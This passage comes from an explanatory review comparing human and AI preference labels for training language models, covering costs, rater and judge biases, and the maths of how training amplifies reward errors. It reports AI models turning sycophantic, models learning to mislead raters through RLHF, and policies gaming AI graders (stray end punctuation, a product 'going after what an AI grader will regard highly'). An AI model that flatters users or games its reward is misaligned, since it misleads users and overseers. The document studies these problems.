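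A judge's agreement with people also does not reliably predict how good the trained model will be. Lee and colleagues' smallest judge agreed with people about 15 points less often than the largest, yet its policy's win rate over SFT was only three points lower. A more detailed prompt raised the large judge's agreement by only two points, but evaluators preferred the resulting policy to the one trained with the basic prompt 59% of the time. The preferred policy's reward model was also less accurate at predicting human choices, at 74.2% against 77.9%. To find out how good a judge is for training, a developer has to train a model with it and have people evaluate the results.

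### Would copying the judge work as well?

All these win rates measure improvement over an SFT model, so they depend on how good the SFT model was. A model strong enough to rate answers can usually write good ones, and Sharma and colleagues tested whether training a chat model on its answers works better than training on its preferences.

The researchers took about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT and trained several base models in two ways. In the feedback condition, they trained each model to imitate GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then used DPO to train it on GPT-4's preferences between answers to the other 90%. They used only 10% for imitation because more example answers had added little in a test with Llama 7B. In the imitation condition, they trained each model on GPT-4's own answers to all the prompts, with no preference training. GPT-4 then compared each model's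 answers to 805 test instructions with those of an older OpenAI model.

Feedback improved the models that had imitated GPT-3.5, often by more than ten points, though Llama 7B gained far less. But for every base model, imitating GPT-4 without feedback worked at least as well. When GPT-4 also supplied the example answers for the first stage, its feedback in the second stage added little or nothing. The same was true with Claude in place of GPT-4. Much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback came from pairing a strong judge with example answers from a weaker model.

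GPT-4 was both the rater in training and the evaluator, with the same prompt for both. This should have favoured the models trained on its preferences, which makes the success of imitation more surprising. But the scores measure GPT-4's preferences, and people might have ranked the models differently.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible cause with a simulated problem that has 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile of quality, and the student's around the 40th. Training the student on preferences between its own attempts improves it, but it stays well below the teacher because those attempts almost never include a very good answer. Training it to copy the teacher works better. This explanation fits a weak starting model, but it is less convincing for the runs in which GPT-4 wrote the example answers, because every preference pair in those runs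 included one answer from GPT-4 and feedback still added almost nothing.

The base model may be part of the explanation, since changing the model affected the win rate much more than changing the answers it trained on. Mistral 7B reached a 71.1% win rate when it trained on comparisons that included its own answers, and 68.5% when answers from the weaker Llama 7B replaced them. Llama 7B reached 45.0% with its own answers and 47.6% with Mistral's.

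Sharma and colleagues warn against extending their result to human feedback. People find it easier to compare answers than to write them, and crowdworkers have little incentive to write detailed ones, so a model can learn things from human preferences that it doesn't learn from human-written examples. For a language model, comparing two answers can take more computation than writing one, because it has to process both.

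None of this overturns Lee and colleagues' comparison of human and AI raters, because both policies started from the same point, but it does make the gains over SFT less impressive. Their summarisation baseline was trained on the summaries attached to Reddit posts, and they did not test a model trained to imitate summaries written by PaLM 2 Large. Such a model might have done as well as either policy with less work.

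### Later comparisons

Experiments that change only the source of the labels are still scarce. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), at Microsoft and the University of California, Los Angeles, mainly tested a way to combine human and AI labels, but their control runs compare GPT-4o's labels with human labels for the same answer pairs. They used two datasets that Lee and colleagues had also used, and trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with DPO. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged each trained model against the SFT model.

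| Source of labels | Win rate over SFT, Anthropic dialogue | Win rate over SFT, Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| People, original labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| People, with some labels reversed | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The first two rows are close. With 4,000 test prompts per dataset, chance alone could move each figure by about a point. On dialogue, training on either set of labels did not clearly improve on the starting model.

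Xu and colleagues call the third row "Human" in their main results. They trained a reward model on all the human labels, then reversed every label that conflicted with its scores, 25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summary labels. This raised the win rate on dialogue by 4.7 points, more than twice the gap between GPT-4o and the original human labels. Careful label cleaning can matter more than who supplied the labels. However, the experiment covers one small model, and a language model judged the results. Nobody seems to have repeated Lee and colleagues' design, with human evaluators, on a current frontier model and published the results.

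### What the labels cost

If the two kinds of feedback give similar results, price is a strong argument for the cheaper one. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 at GPT-4's 2023 prices. Each label took two calls, one for each order of the answers, and each call used about 830 input tokens and 61 output tokens. They estimated $0.67 for a human label, based on a commercial rate of $0.11 per 50 words and an average of 304 words to read. By these estimates, AI labelling was more than ten times cheaper, not counting the cost of training human raters or setting up the AI judge.

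| Source | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| *AlpacaFarm* | $0.30 | $0.006 |
| Lee and colleagues | $0.67 | $0.06 |
| Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?* | $1.30 | $0.01–0.02 |

The AI figure in the last row, unlike those in the other rows, also covers writing the prompt and both answers. Nearly all of that money goes on judging, since the judge votes 32 times on each pair. A single vote on a pair of summaries costs about 0.06 cents, compared with almost 3 cents per call in Lee and colleagues' estimate. The human figure is an estimate based on what an earlier project paid its crowdworkers.

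Banerjee and colleagues compared models trained on human data with models trained on synthetic data at the same cost. They trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, first to imitate the winning answers and then with DPO. For helpfulness, $1,000 buys 769 human examples or about 98,000 synthetic ones. Synthetic data matched or beat every human dataset at every budget where they tested both. Most of the gains from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars, then levelled off or declined. On helpfulness, human data overtook the best synthetic result only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models.

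Human data never matched synthetic data for training models to summarize. Llama-3.1-8B reached a 59% win rate against reference summaries with $13,000 of human data, and 72% with synthetic data. Price doesn't fully explain the gap. About 10,300 summary pairs cost $200 if they are synthetic and $13,000 if they are human, but Qwen-2.5-7B did worse even with 12,000 human examples than with a few hundred dollars' worth of synthetic ones.

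These results are useful to someone planning a budget, but they don't isolate the effect of the rater, because the prompts and answers also differ between the two kinds of data. Models trained on the synthetic data were also first trained to copy a tuned chat model, so the effect that Sharma and colleagues described may account for much of their lead. The evaluator was again a language model, although it agreed with two human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other.

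The choice of human dataset also made a large difference. Training on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which treats Reddit votes on comments as preferences, made all three models worse. Banerjee and colleagues think this is partly because votes reflect humour and visibility as well as helpfulness. Lee and colleagues had tried the same dataset with both human and AI labels, and neither gave a meaningful improvement once they adjusted for length. Since AI labels didn't help either, forum comments may be poor material for training an assistant.

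### What "comparable" means

Lee and colleagues describe RLAIF as performing comparably to RLHF because evaluators approved of the two policies about equally often, on average, for Reddit summaries and helpful dialogue. A head-to-head result of 50% could mean that the policies wrote nearly identical summaries or that each was plainly better on half of the posts.

The researchers read the summaries and found that many were similar, but some differences seemed consistent. The RLHF policy sometimes invented plausible details, such as an age of 20 for an author who had not given one. The RLAIF policy did this less in the cases they noticed, but it sometimes wrote run-on sentences, and several of its summaries ended with "How do I get over this?" when the author had not asked that. A blind rating of 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence found no significant difference, though a sample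 that small could easily miss one.

The reward models differed more clearly. On pairs held back from training, the model trained on human labels predicted people's choices 79.3% of the time for summaries, and the one trained on AI labels 74.2%. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 76.0% and 67.8%. The two policies therefore won similar approval even though they were trained towards different targets. Similar approval on these tasks is good evidence that AI labels can replace human ones without making the average answer worse, but weak evidence that the two models behave alike, especially in ways the evaluators never had to judge.

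## What errors do human raters put into the training signal?

Human raters share some consistent mistakes, which training passes on to the model rather than averaging out. The best-studied is a preference for answers that agree with the user. It can make a model sycophantic, meaning it endorses what the user believes or wants to hear even when that is false or unsound.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained partly on human feedback. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, the assistants became less accurate, by up to 27% for Llama 2. When a user challenged an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. These models are old, but the experiments prompted a search for the cause that is still going on.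 Researchers first suspected human preference labels.

### What the labels reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues studied what raters had rewarded in 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to predict the crowdworker's choice from these features. It was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data, so the features captured most of what a reward model could learn.

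Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors that raters would prefer an answer. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also helped. When the user is right, a truthful answer also matches the user's beliefs, and the regression could not separate those cases from the ones where the user is wrong.

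Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, made that separation for three datasets. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user, on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement, and judged whether the user's claim was valid. Its judgments of inappropriate agreement matched human judgments about 92% of the time. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the percentage in which it was the less agreeable one.

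| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and ties were the most common result in every dataset. Much of the preference also concerns valid claims, where agreeing is correct. These results count against the simple explanation that people like flattery and models learn to supply it. But the bottom row shows a real problem in some data. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own prompts, the preference for agreement is largest when the user is wrong about a moral or personal matter. Community Alignment, a dataset built to study differences in values, whose annotators came from five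 countries, shows a slight preference the other way.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that labels can mislead a reward model even when each one is reasonable. If most users in a dataset are right, the reward model may learn to score agreement highly in general, including agreement with users who are wrong. The researchers did not train any models on the labels, so they could not check how often this happens.

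### How training amplifies a small preference

A weak preference in the labels can still have a large effect on the trained model. Shapira and colleagues work out when it does. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let A be 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that corrects the user. Under the exact solution for the ideal policy,

agreement after training − agreement before = Cov(A, exp(β × r)) / Z(x),

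where the covariance is over answers from the base policy and Z(x) is the average of exp(β × r) over the same answers. Z(x) is always positive. Training therefore raises agreement with a false belief exactly when agreement is positively correlated, under the base policy, with exp(β × reward).

Suppose the base policy agrees with the user 40% of the time, and every agreeing answer has a reward 0.5 higher than every correction. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this gap means that raters choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.5β), which gives 52% agreement at β = 1 and 83% at β = 4. If corrections instead have a reward 0.5 higher, agreement falls to 8% at β = 4. The same optimisation can therefore reduce or increase sycophancy, depending on which answers have the higher reward.

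HH-RLHF gives a rough estimate of the reward gap to expect. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of comparisons, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.35. If a reward model favored agreement with false beliefs by that amount and the answers differed in no other way, the rate of agreement would rise from 40% to 73% at β = 4.

The effect also depends on how often the base policy already agrees with the false belief. If it agrees only 1% of the time, the original gap of 0.5 and β = 4 would raise that only to 7%. A model that reliably gives the right answer is therefore harder to corrupt than one whose answers already varied.

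Real rewards vary from answer to answer, so the gap in average reward between agreeing answers and corrections does not by itself determine whether training increases agreement. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while nine in ten corrections have a reward of 0 and the tenth, an unusually good explanation, has a reward of 3. Agreement has the higher average reward, and light training at β = 0.5 raises it from 40% to 45% of answers. Heavier training at β = 2 favors the rare excellent corrections so strongly that agreement drops to 11%. If the rare high-reward answers are flattering ones instead, heavier training can increase agreement even when corrections have the higher average reward.

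Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction can create the gap in their average reward scores. The gap depends on the average log odds of the agreeing answer winning, not on how often it wins. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log odds are slightly negative, so the reward model scores corrections higher on average.

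Shapira and colleagues then measured the gap in practice, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers supporting the user and 64 accurate answers. Public reward models trained on human comparisons scored all 128. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers written to support the user scored higher on average, and this share hardly changed between reward models of 0.4 billion and 7 billion parameters.

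The sign of the gap also predicted how optimisation changed sycophancy. The researchers sampled answers from another model and kept the one with the highest reward. Sampling more answers made the chosen answer more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where the reward was higher for agreement, and less likely on the others. A model tuned with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than the SFT model it started from.

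The 30–40% figure probably reflects more than a preference for agreement. An instruction to support the user produces encouraging prose as well as agreement, and reward models may score that encouragement higher. The researchers did not control for length or warmth. One of the published prompts asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, so there is no error to correct. The theory assumes unlimited labels and perfect optimisation, and the reward models were much smaller than those many developers use.

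Sharma, Tong and colleagues optimised answers with the reward model used to train Claude 2, and measured how often the resulting answers repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. This became rarer when they chose the best of up to 32 samples from an earlier Claude model, but more common when they trained Claude 2 itself with reinforcement learning. The theory helps explain the difference. The covariance depends on the starting model's answers, so the same reward model can make one model more sycophantic and another less. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so preference training cannot be the only cause.

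### Correcting the reward

If the reward favours agreement with false beliefs, a developer can subtract something from it. Shapira and colleagues propose the reward r(x, y) − λ × A(x, y) on prompts that contain a false belief. They prove that the best choice of λ is

λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀)),

where m₁ is the average of exp(β × r) over the base policy's agreeing answers and m₀ is the average over its corrections. In the first example above, this gives λ = 0.5, which cancels the gap and leaves agreement at 40%. Of all the policies that are no more sycophantic than the base policy, the result is the closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. The aim is to lose as little as possible of what the training was for.

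They did not train a model with this penalty. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted an agreement score from the reward and found less sycophancy in the answers selected with the adjusted reward. That result makes the general idea plausible, but it doesn't show whether the minimal penalty preserves more of a model's usefulness than a cruder one. The penalty only stops sycophancy from growing, so a base policy that agrees too often will continue to do so. It also requires a detector that can recognise both false beliefs and endorsements of them. A policy in training could learn to endorse beliefs in ways the detector misses, for example by choosing which facts to mention.

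### When users supply the ratings

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product involved a different kind of human feedback. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company responded by changing the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

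The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this change, combined with others involving memory and fresher data, weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

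OpenAI did not publish its weights, but an example with invented numbers shows how adding a reward could do this. Suppose the primary reward scores corrections 0.5 higher than agreement with a false belief, while the users' reward scores agreement 1.0 higher. With weights of 80% on the primary reward and 20% on the users' reward, corrections keep an advantage of 0.2. At β = 4, a policy that began at 40% agreement falls to 23%. Changing only the weights, to 60% and 40%, gives agreement an advantage of 0.1, and the same policy rises from 40% to 50% agreement.

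OpenAI's checks before release also missed the problem. The model did well on automated tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, as would be expected if the bias came from users' own preferences. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company has since said that it will test for sycophancy before releases and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking one.

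The episode is weak evidence about the comparisons used in ordinary RLHF. Paid raters compare two answers side by side, follow written instructions, and work for someone who can check the results, whereas ChatGPT users see one answer, choose whether to rate it, and apply their own standards. OpenAI did not say whether its primary reward came from people, models or both, but that reward had been restraining sycophancy.

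The most important difference between the two kinds of label may be that the user who presses the button also wrote the prompt. Someone who believes that muscle turns into fat will tend to rate an answer that says so as correct, even without wanting flattery. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophancy when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, and that separating the two jobs would reduce it. They have not tested this. The large gap for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena fits the conjecture, but the three datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and instructions. Separating the jobs would also leave another bias, because a rater who doesn't share the user's belief may still prefer the kinder answer.

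### Familiar wording

Raters also seem to favour text that reads the way they expect. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*, and connect it to psychological findings that people like what they have met before and judge easily processed statements to be truer. They model the reward as

r(x, y) = u(x, y) + α × log π₀(y|x) + noise,

where u is the answer's real usefulness. The second term uses a base model's probability for the answer as a measure of how typical it is. If α is above zero, raters reward typical text beyond what its usefulness earns.

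To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and correctness rating, and found that the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 (±0.07) when they measured typicality with Llama 3.1 405B Base, and at 0.65 (±0.07) with another base model, GLM 4.5.

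I would be too quick to call all of this bias, one might think, and the design does leave room for doubt.

Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear prose is often conventional, so α may partly reflect a real difference in quality.

Inserting this reward into the exact solution raises the starting probabilities to a power:

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^γ × exp(β × u(x, y)), with γ = 1 + αβ.

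When several answers are equally useful, only the first factor distinguishes them. Suppose someone asks a model to name a drink, and the base policy outputs coffee 70% of the time and tea 30%. With α = 0.57, the share of coffee rises to 79% at β = 1 and 94% at β = 4, although neither answer is better. The researchers estimated α from the average log probability per token, so their figure does not apply directly to the probability of a long answer, which is why the example uses one-word answers.

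Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse. It does little harm when a question has one right answer, but it matters for fiction, brainstorming or simulated opinion surveys. In one illustration, five separate requests for a joke about coffee all produce the same joke. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking for five jokes together with their probabilities. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a direct request did. The method needs no retraining, but it leaves the bias in the reward.

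Rater bias is only one possible cause of the narrowing. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that standard RLHF can nearly eliminate a minority preference even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, because the KL penalty carries over the leanings of the starting model. The paper replaces that penalty with a term that favours varied output, so that the ideal policy reproduces the split of opinion in the reward model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites evidence that some models lose most of their diversity during DPO and others during supervised fine-tuning, before any rater has compared two answers.

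### Confident answers

Checking facts takes more effort than noticing a confident tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) first examined what overall quality ratings capture. One group of crowdworkers marked ten kinds of errors in 900 texts, including summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Another group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered ratings the most, while factual errors and misstatements of the prompt lowered them much less.

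The workers who marked errors had trouble judging facts separately from an answer's other qualities. As a check, the researchers sometimes showed them an answer to a different prompt. Being off topic did not make its facts less accurate, but workers marked more factual errors in it. They had apparently decided that the answer was bad and then found errors to support that judgment.

To test the effect of tone, the researchers told models to answer either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way, and hid these instructions from the workers. They also checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. The workers missed many factual errors, and missed more when the answer sounded confident. They found more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, perhaps because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

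Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. This does not show which causes the other, since confidence may be more justified in a good answer. The evidence that training makes the problem worse is even weaker. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta tuned with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got similar quality ratings, but the models also differed in size and training data. Hosking and colleagues call this finding preliminary.

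They suggest using a selected group of trained, well-motivated raters, or carefully combining several raters' judgments. The instructions raters receive also matter, though InstructGPT's hedging suggests that telling raters to reward humility can make a model hedge too much.

### Wrong answers that persuade

Sycophancy and confidence are most harmful together, when an answer defends a user's mistake well enough to convince the rater. To build such answers, Sharma, Tong and colleagues took 266 common misconceptions, sampled 4,096 answers for each from a model told to agree with the user, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They compared it with two kinds of truthful answer, a bare correction and a correction with an explanation.

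The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive falsehood above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually scored it above the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions the falsehood still scored higher 45% of the time. These errors can't be attributed entirely to human raters, because the reward model was trained on human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness.

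The researchers therefore showed crowdworkers pairs of explained corrections and falsehoods, with five workers judging each pair. The workers usually chose the truth, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging someone else's claim without internet access, and sometimes the better-argued side was wrong. They did not hold the false belief themselves and had no user to please, so having different people write the prompts and rate the responses does not solve this problem.

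Adding raters makes a majority label more accurate only if the raters are right more often than not. If five independent raters are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 68% of the time. If they are each right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 32% of the time, which is worse than using a single rater.

An imperfect reward model can still reduce sycophancy, though by less than a perfect one would. When the researchers used Claude 2's reward model to choose among 4,096 answers from the model told to agree, the chosen answer was sycophantic for about 75% of the hardest misconceptions. A reward model that always preferred the truth would have brought this down to about 25%. The researchers closed part of this gap, without any new labels, by adding a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation that the reward model scored.

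In these experiments, the researchers gave the instruction to mislead. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) argues that ordinary training can have a similar effect without such an instruction, because a model that earns reward by convincing its raters can become more convincing without becoming more accurate. Raters with relevant expertise, more time and access to sources should be harder to fool, but they cost more.

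## What errors do AI raters put into the training signal?

Judge models make errors of their own. Researchers can measure several of these by changing something that should not affect a comparison, such as the order of the two answers, and checking whether the judge's choice changes. Koo, Lee and colleagues ran an early and broad set of these tests in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023). They had 16 models answer 50 questions, then had the same models judge the answers in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. Crowdworkers took smaller versions of most of the tests.

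The table shows how often the crowdworkers and three of the judges made each kind of choice. The first column counts pairs where the rater picked the same position in both orders, but only for the position that rater favoured more.

| Rater | Same position twice | Longer answer | Own answer | Answer said to have majority support | Answer paired with an irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
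| GPT-4 | 17% | 56% | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 38% | 63% | 58% | 86% | 6% |
| Vicuna 13B | 32% | 53% | 27% | 81% | 78% |
| People | 20% | 52% | – | 47% | 35% |
| Random choice | 25% | 50% | 24% | 25% | 25% |

These judges are long out of date, as Koo and colleagues expected, and current ones may have much smaller or larger errors. The tests still show which errors are possible and how hard some are to measure.

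### Position in the prompt

A judge with a position bias favours an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Position decided GPT-4's choice on 23% of pairs and ChatGPT's on 41%, counting bias towards either the first or the second answer. Baize, a small open model, picked whichever answer came second on 95% of pairs.

Smaller judges seem to have a stronger position bias. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, PaLM 2 Large picked the same position both times in 18% of cases, the next size down in 21%, and Extra-Small in 56%. In those cases, the largest judge nearly always picked the first summary, while the two smaller ones nearly always picked the second.

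An evaluation that ignores position bias can give badly wrong results. For example, it might compare two equally good policies and always show the first policy's answer first. If the judges' choices split evenly whenever position doesn't determine them, PaLM 2 Large would prefer the first policy in 58% of comparisons, and Extra-Small would prefer it in only 23%.

Newer models' choices can still depend on the order of the options. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked frontier models to choose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Reversing the order of a pair moved the models' preference probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

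For training, though, position bias is probably the easiest of these errors to tolerate. The policy doesn't control where its answer appears, so it cannot learn to exploit the bias if researchers vary the order. Lee and colleagues averaged over both orders, which moves the affected labels towards a tie. This loses information in more than half of the comparisons for Extra-Small. Yet the policy trained on that judge's labels did almost as well as the one trained on the large judge's, so the remaining comparisons may have been enough.

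### Length and familiar text

A policy does control the length and style of its answers, so a judge's preference for either can change what the model writes.

Koo and colleagues' length test can't easily separate bias from good judgment, because a longer answer may also be more complete. Most of the larger judges picked the longer answer more than half of the time. GPT-4 did so 71% of the time when large models had written the answers, but 46% of the time when small models had. A judge that simply rewarded length would have favoured longer answers in both groups. Crowdworkers picked the longer answer 52% of the time, which suggests almost no length bias in people and is hard to reconcile with the length effects in Lee and colleagues' human evaluations. The size of the effect probably depends on the task and on which answers are compared.

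Self-preference is even harder to measure, because a strong model may be right to prefer its own answers. GPT-4 chose its own answer 78% of the time regardless of which answer was shown first, but it was also the strongest model in the test. Koo and colleagues argue that quality does not explain such results, because an automatic comparison with reference answers gave all the models similar scores, about 0.81 to 0.86. But those models differed greatly in ability, so the measure may not be sensitive enough to settle the question.

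The researchers also replaced the anonymous labels in the prompt with the models' real names. GPT-4's rate of choosing itself fell to 6%, but this may not mean that its self-preference weakened. With names in the prompt, the position of the answers decided 79% of GPT-4's choices, so it could consistently prefer any answer, including its own, on at most 21% of pairs.

Song's April 2026 survey still lists judges' preference for text from their own model family as a source of bias, along with length and position. One possible cause is the typicality effect described in the last section. A model assigns high probability to text like its own and may also rate it higher. If so, a judge could favour its own text without recognising it.

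An AI judge can favour answers close to its own style, even when both answers in a pair come from the policy, as they often do in preference training. The policy then drifts towards that style. If the same judge also evaluates the trained model, the drift looks like improvement. A judge from another model family, or a human evaluator, is more likely to detect it.

### Majorities and irrelevant remarks

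For the majority test, Koo and colleagues added a false statement to the judge's instructions, for example that 85% of people believed one answer was better. ChatGPT then chose that answer 86% of the time and InstructGPT 85%. People followed the false majority too, but only 47% of the time.

GPT-4's score of zero is odd, because a judge that ignored the statement would still agree with it on some pairs by chance. The statement may have pushed GPT-4 toward the opposite choice. For training, a label swayed by the statement in either direction is an error, because it depends on something other than the answers.

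The last test added an irrelevant sentence about one of the systems, such as a claim that it likes to eat oranges and apples. This affected Vicuna far more than people, but it hardly affected ChatGPT. Koo and colleagues conclude that AI judges are on average more biased than people, although the strongest judges were less swayed by irrelevant remarks than the crowdworkers were.

In both tests, the misleading statement was in the judge's instructions, which a policy in training could not change. An answer that itself contains a claim like "most specialists agree" or cites an impressive institution is more worrying for training. Koo and colleagues did not test such answers, and a judge might treat a claim inside an answer differently.

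### Does AI feedback avoid human bias?

A judge model did not write the user's prompt and has no stake in the user's belief. It can apply the same written criteria to a hundred thousand pairs of responses.

Judge models may inherit human biases, because they learn from human text and developers have usually tuned them on human preferences as well. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases known from people and found each bias in at least some of the models. It tested them as decision-makers rather than as judges, so it makes it plausible that judges' labels carry inherited biases but doesn't measure this. Lee and colleagues warn that a judge may pass its biases on to the labels, and that reinforcement learning may then amplify them.

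Evidence on sycophancy, the most important error, is mostly indirect. None of Koo and colleagues' six tests measures whether a judge prefers an answer because it agrees with the user.

Language models can detect sycophancy when prompted to look for it, as the grader in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study did. In ordinary preference training, a judge is asked only which answer is better, and it may favor an answer partly because it agrees with the user.

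*TASTE* offers a hint that this can happen. Like the researchers who scored the proposals, the models were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. Yet when two proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' written justifications suggested that the question had driven the choice, compared with 5% when the proposals answered different questions. Giving too much credit for doing what was asked is related to sycophancy, but differs from it because no one in these prompts held a false belief. The error persisted in the strongest models available in August 2026.

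A fairly simple test could show whether AI feedback is less sycophantic than human feedback. Researchers could write pairs of answers, matched for length and warmth, in which only one answer endorses a user's mistake, and have both AI judges and people rate the same pairs. Until someone reports such a comparison for current AI judges, the claim that AI feedback is less sycophantic is a guess.

### Why one judge's error can spread

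An AI rater's consistent error can be rare in the labelled data and still become common after training, because training moves the chat model towards the answers that the rater overrates.

Suppose 2% of a policy's answers end with a false claim to have checked the facts. The judge gives those answers a reward 1.5 higher than the others, so it picks them over other answers 82% of the time. Only about 4% of random pairs contain exactly one such answer, so the error lowers labeller agreement by roughly three percentage points, which a developer could easily overlook. At β = 3, training multiplies the odds of the false claim by exp(4.5), or about 90, which raises its share of answers from 2% to 65%.

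Ten people with mixed opinions would produce a very different result. Suppose one overrates the false claim as much as the judge does, while the other nine mildly dislike it and pick answers containing it 38% of the time. If each person labels a tenth of the pairs, the group picks those answers 42% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of −0.32. The same training then cuts the share of answers containing the claim from 2% to less than 1%.

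The other nine people protect the policy only because they do not make the same mistake. If all ten overrated the claim as the judge does, the trained policy would again include it in 65% of its answers. People do share some errors, including a preference for confident prose, but a varied group shares fewer of them, and a developer who uses one judge for every label loses that advantage. Lee and colleagues point out that training a reward model on a judge's labels amounts to distillation, or copying one model's behaviour into another. The reward model therefore learns the judge's mistakes as well.

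Trained policies find weaknesses of this kind. Lee and colleagues noticed that their summarisers often added stray full stops or spaces at the end, possibly because the reward models scored such endings higher. They removed these symbols before showing the summaries to people. Policies trained on human labels also added them, so AI judges were not the only possible cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", which might not match what the user wants. This is a commentator's impression of a finished product and does not establish that AI feedback caused the behaviour.

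### Where judges lack competence

A judge can also be wrong because the task is too hard for it. *TASTE* tests this on research proposals, where no program can check the answer and expert judgment is the usual standard. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored the proposals for each question, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

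Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Anthropic's Fable 5 chose the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time. The other models did worse, with the lowest at about 41%, and none was clearly different from chance.

Baig and colleagues estimate agreement between people at 77%, but the estimate is somewhat indirect. For each pair of proposals, they used scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the first researcher, and often a different person had scored each proposal. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

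Fable 5's lead over the other models could be partly luck. Each model's score has an uncertainty of about ten percentage points either way, and the researchers tested 19 models. If all 19 had guessed at random on 92 pairs, the best would typically have scored close to 60%. Better evidence of skill is that Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time.

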